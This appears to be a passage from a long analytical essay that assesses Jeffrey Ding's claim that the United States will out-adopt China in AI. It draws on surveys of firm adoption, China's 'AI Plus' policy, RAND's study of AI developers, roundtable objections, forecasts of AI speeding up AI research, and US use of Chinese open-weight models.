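Counting workers instead of firms makes an even bigger difference. Allen compares the figure of about 18 percent of firms with 78 percent of the labour force in a survey of executives, which presumably counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI. Much of this use is limited. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a census supplement in which 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three business functions or fewer.

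In 2024, the software company SAS and a market research firm ran one of the few surveys in which Chinese and American organisations were asked the same question. In SAS's *Global Market Research*, 83 percent of Chinese organisations and 65 percent of American ones reported using generative AI. But only 19 percent of the Chinese organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 24 percent of the American ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate*.

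| What the survey or estimate counted | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI (Microsoft) | 2025; early 2026 | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Generative AI users, whole population (official count) | December 2025 | 42.8% | – |
| Workers using generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | – | 41% |
| Firms using AI in any function (Census Bureau) | December 2025 to May 2026 | – | 17–20% |
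| Organisations using generative AI (SAS) | 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations with full implementation (Asia Business Daily) | 2024 | 19% | 24% |

About 23 percent of Chinese users had reached full implementation, compared with 37 percent of American users, assuming that every organisation with full implementation also counted as a user. This looks like the shallow cloud use of 2018, though many Chinese organisations may have only just started. The survey is weak evidence either way. SAS sells AI software, and the sample covered only organisations with at least 500 employees, according to heise's *Survey*, a German news report. Other comparisons of the two countries give contradictory results depending on their criteria, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

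The total volume of AI use in China is a poor measure of adoption by ordinary firms. In March 2026 the head of the National Data Administration announced that the country was using 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that models process) a day. Yang attributes most of this to ByteDance, whose Doubao model alone accounted for over 120 trillion, mainly because generating video takes so many tokens.

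Using AI does not guarantee a return either. In a September 2026 survey of 205 executives in China, almost half said returns had fallen short of expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). Western firms have also seen limited results. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of firms used AI, but its effects on productivity and employment were still small.

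### "AI Plus" and the factory floor

The Chinese government is trying to speed up AI adoption through its "AI Plus" policy, introduced in 2024 and expanded in August 2025. The policy aims for 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). A manufacturing plan that followed in December 2025 sets targets for individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles, Hao Chen of Harvard says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. Percentage targets carry the same risk of shallow use as the earlier drive to sign firms up to the cloud.

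China's emphasis on adoption may not be entirely voluntary. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to American limits on its access to advanced chips.

In an April 2026 working paper, Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School call China's approach "diffusion-forward". They argue that the state wants AI mainly as an input to factories, robots and logistics, where China already has scale. More than 2,000 government funds invest in favoured industries, and local governments turn central goals into their own projects. In the paper's main case, as summarised by the HBS AI Institute, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its humanoid robots into local car-parts supply chains. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June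 2025 and its thousandth that December. That is impressive manufacturing, achieved with government backing, but it doesn't show how much useful work the robots do for customers.

*AI Development in the United States and China*, a study by the research organisation RAND, also finds that Chinese AI companies lean towards industry. The researchers classified companies that develop AI and did not ask firms whether they use it, although Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, presents the study as a survey. According to a detailed Chinese account, Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), the researchers collected 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and company lists. They kept for-profit firms that developed their own AI and excluded those that merely deployed it, which left 743 American and 438 Chinese firms. AI search agents then classified the firms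 using public information, and people checked a random sample of 25.

About 19 percent of the developers in each country built foundation models, the large general models that others build applications on. The two countries differed more in their applications. Among Chinese developers, 30 percent served manufacturing and 12 percent made humanoid robots, compared with 15 and 2 percent of American developers. American developers more often worked in health care, scientific research and cybersecurity. About 16 percent of Chinese developers built AI mainly for use inside their own corporate group, compared with 10 percent of American developers. That fits the preference for keeping AI in-house. But RAND left out firms that only use AI, so its data can't show whether AI has spread further through Chinese industry than through American industry.

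The Chinese figures are also less complete. A second account, Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), notes that the evidence came mainly from English-language sources and that many Chinese banks, power companies and other state firms disclose little about the AI they develop.

Chen and Rithmire concede that the strategy has serious constraints. Heavy industrial investment has strained public finances, and wider use of AI could worsen excess production, weak demand at home, trade disputes abroad and youth unemployment. Job protection already slows automation. Lawfare describes a 2025 ruling in which a Chinese court held that replacing a worker with AI was not valid grounds for dismissal.

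The robots are not ready for many jobs. In the Rajawali interview, Chen says that their hands still lack human dexterity and that models trained on text are poorly suited to judging distance and movement on a production line. Chen thinks solving these problems could take five to ten years. The great majority of China's AI firms and investment are in a few developed cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou.

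## Does US-China AI competition turn on adoption?

Ding expects the United States to keep its lead over China in AI because he thinks the American economy is better placed to use it. The reasoning has five steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Such technologies shift power between countries by raising productivity across whole economies.
3. Productivity rises only as firms in many industries adopt the technology, which takes decades.
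4. China adopts new technologies slowly in most of its economy.
5. The American lead should therefore last.

Ding has sounded more confident over time that the United States will lead China in spreading AI. In an April 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), he said it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale. That October, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he wrote that the United States was "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI. In a 2026 interview with the investment bank UBS, he said it would be "very surprising" for China to emerge as the leader.

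Ding became more confident in his argument without adding much evidence. He told UBS that China trails in cloud computing and in digitizing business records, much the same case he made to Congress in 2023. In the same interview, he recommended discounting surveys in which 90 percent of businesses claim to use AI, because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate their answers. That is good advice, but it applies equally to his own figure that 85 percent of American firms use the cloud.

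### A broad base of engineers

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, attributes faster adoption in some countries to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that widen the pool of engineers who can work with a new general-purpose technology. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding said that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on good channels between Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City.

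Ding told UBS that he looks for developers who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and show how it could fit into a company's work. These developers are not star researchers, and a country needs many of them. It also needs ways to spread their knowledge, such as close ties between universities and industry.

Ding counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, China had 29 and the United States had 159. In a 2023 interview with ChinaTalk, he described a very similar test but gave figures of about 100 for China and 400 for the United States. The American advantage is large either way, but the counts differ so much that they must depend heavily on the years or conferences chosen.

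A bigger problem is that conference papers measure research. A university with no published AI researcher may still train hundreds of competent engineers, and a count of universities ignores how many students each one teaches. Ding also points out that the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers with both academic and corporate authors as China did from 2015 to 2019. These papers show contact between universities and companies, but they are also research. Ding is right that the huge number of computer science graduates in China is weak evidence of their quality, but the evidence he offers instead measures something closer to innovation capacity than to the ordinary skills in his theory.

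The figures also predate most of China's effort to train AI engineers. The education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, so the first students in it would have graduated after the 2020–2021 count. Ding said in early 2023 that it was too soon to judge the results, but he found signs that Beijing favours research over schooling. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its output on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, and a far larger share on R&D.

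### Limits and advice

Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument applies less to military power, control of supply chains or national prestige than to economic growth. He accepts that analysts may be right to focus on invention in the first three areas. Adoption still matters there, since an army can be first to field an advanced weapon but slow to equip most of its units with it. Ding also told ChinaTalk that economic strength is the easiest kind of power to convert into other kinds. But that conversion takes time, so a sudden military advantage from AI is still possible under his theory.

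Ding first advised Congress to stay calm and not overrate China. He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced the 1979 steel memorandum and closed in 1995. He wants more money for community colleges that train AI workers, and for centres and field services that help small businesses adopt new techniques. In the roundtable, he added that the United States should not shut out Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers.

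Ding also told the senators not to reject AI regulation for fear that China would race ahead. He thinks sensible rules could even help adoption. Accidents set back nuclear power for years, and a highly visible AI failure could have a similar effect. The comparison supports rules that prevent serious accidents, but a rule that adds paperwork without making AI safer would only slow adoption.

Part of the case for regulation is out of date. In 2023 Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese large language models trailed by "years, not months". By 2024 Ding acknowledged that some Chinese models were beating the strongest Western models on certain benchmarks, and the best Chinese models are now only months behind the American frontier. This is consistent with a diffusion deficit, since a China with excellent labs and slow businesses fits the definition better than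 a China that is behind at both. But when the gap was years, a rule that delayed American labs by six months would almost certainly not have lost them the lead. Now it might, so the advice on regulation depends much more on the claim that adoption matters most.

The forecast of a lasting American lead also depends on US policy. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding credits the Trump administration with recognising slow adoption as a bottleneck. But he says it has done far more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to improve it, and compares its efforts to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. He told UBS that he worries most about restrictions on foreign students and cuts in support for higher education.

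### Objections from the roundtable

Drezner's objection that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance is weaker for AI than for most candidates. Ding's 2024 essay cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to qualify than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. Firms in many industries already use AI, though use alone doesn't show that it will transform those industries.

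Drezner also objects that if a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it, few politicians will have a reason to act. Ding replies that the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that mainly subsidises American chipmaking, are the right kind of long-term investment if the government carries them out. Leaders who can't plan that far ahead, he adds, can at least avoid harming themselves. He also says that his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers, and that using the answer is up to policymakers. That is fair, but the delay is a problem for scholars too, because nobody can check a forecast about the 2040s in time to help those deciding policy now.

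Kang's objection is about size. China has about four times America's population, so it would match America's total output if its output per person reached only a quarter of the American level. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and endorses a measure by the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies total output by output per person. By this measure, a China with the same total output as America would have only a quarter of its power. To match America's power, China would need half of America's output per person, which would make its economy twice as large.

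By the same measure, Japan in the early 1990s would have had 60 percent of American power, based on Ding's figures of 71 percent of American output and 85 percent of American output per person. China today would have about 10 percent, since Ding puts its total output at 65 percent of America's. But Ding's figures for Japan are inconsistent. He says Japan had about half of America's population, so 85 percent of American output per person would mean only about 42 percent of American output. The 71 percent probably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. Using 42 percent instead lowers Japan's score to about 36 percent, which makes it a weaker challenger and supports Kang's argument that it was too small.

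A China with twice America's output would also probably be more powerful than the United States. A country can buy ships, missiles and data centres out of total output, even if it must spend more on feeding and policing a larger population. Kang's point therefore holds in part: China could become a formidable rival while adopting technology less thoroughly than the United States.

Kang adds that, by Ding's own account, productivity gains produced 78 percent of China's growth from 1978 to 2007, which suggests that China could keep catching up. But Ding's 2024 essay reports that China's productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in 2009–2018. Productivity growth also slowed in many other countries, so slow adoption in China can't be the whole explanation.

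Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. Ding does not address this in his roundtable reply. In the earlier ChinaTalk interview, Teddy Collins, a former White House technology official, had raised a similar question, suggesting that a few companies could deliver software to almost everyone at hardly any extra cost. Ding conceded that his forecasts of multi-decade delays might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He added that researchers had found that the time from a technology's first use to its adoption by half the firms in a typical industry had shortened only slightly.

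If AI can do the work of the engineers who install and adapt it, the American advantage in skills will matter less. A parts maker in inland China that can't hire an AI engineer would gain more from such a system than an American firm that already employs several. AI could also help the Chinese firm sort out its records, but managers would still have to decide which tasks to hand over and who gives up control of what. So adoption could still be the deciding factor, but there would be less reason to expect America to win at it.

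### If AI speeds up AI research

Ding's argument also assumes that no country can gain a decisive lead through invention before its rivals have time to adopt. AI that helps to build better AI could make this assumption false. Each improvement would speed up the research that produces the next one, and the labs could use it without waiting for ordinary firms to reorganise.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this has begun at one leading American company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had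 several plausible interpretations.

The estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to bring its predictions forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the member who expected it soonest put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

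If AI progress speeds up, a country can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Suppose Chinese labs always reach each level of ability six months after American ones. If the American labs double their pace and the Chinese labs do the same six months later, the delay is still six months, but it now contains a year's worth of progress at the old pace. At triple the pace, it would contain eighteen months' worth. If the stronger system could break through a rival's cyber defences, for instance, those six months might matter more than decades of adoption.

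Ding comes closest to answering this question in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), where he describes a "diffusion marathon" with no clear finish line rather than a sprint to artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. The history of electricity supports his view that firms reorganise slowly. It is less useful for predicting how fast AI itself will improve, because AI could help with the research that improves it, and electricity could not.

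Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a better defence of his position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so progress may be slower in less clearly defined work, such as running a hospital or a factory.

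The AI Futures Project's forecasts thus challenge Ding's premise that a new technology shifts power only through decades of adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan support that premise, at least for economic effects. Neither group's argument depends on whether China adopts AI more slowly than the United States. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that large-scale use determines power, but says China "may already be years ahead" in adoption, citing AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Large, state-backed projects like these count as adoption, but they are little evidence of adoption by the small and medium-sized firms that Ding considers most important.

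Ding's account still looks more plausible for economic growth. METR measured the speed of research inside a single company, and surveys of Western firms have so far found that AI has only small effects on productivity. The forecasters' worry is more serious for military and cyber power, which Ding's theory was never meant to cover.

An American lead in 2030 would not show which account was right, because both predict one. The strongest labs are American, and War on the Rocks reports that China is building fewer AI data centres and that its policymakers care more about near-term adoption than artificial general intelligence. But the two accounts lead to different policies. If research compounds, keeping advanced chips and trade secrets from China is worth more than Ding thinks, and training ordinary engineers is worth less.

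### Chinese models abroad

Ding's concept of diffusion capacity concerns a state's own economy, but Chinese models are also spreading through other countries, including the United States. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The report found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

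By Ding's reasoning, this is partly good news for the United States. An American firm that becomes more productive with a Chinese model adds to American output, just as American industry once benefited from German chemistry. Banning Chinese models only from sensitive systems would keep most of that gain, while a general ban would slow American adoption to deny China a success that earns it little money, since anyone can download the models.

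China may gain more influence in poorer countries, where price matters most. A Harvard Kennedy School interview raises the possibility that DeepSeek and Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, will build a shared system of models, chips and applications at home, then export it. How much power this gave China would depend on what customers bought. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides and can later switch to another, but a country that has filled its data centres with Huawei chips would find it much harder to change supplier. China could therefore gain influence abroad through its hardware even if most of its own small firms were slow to adopt AI.
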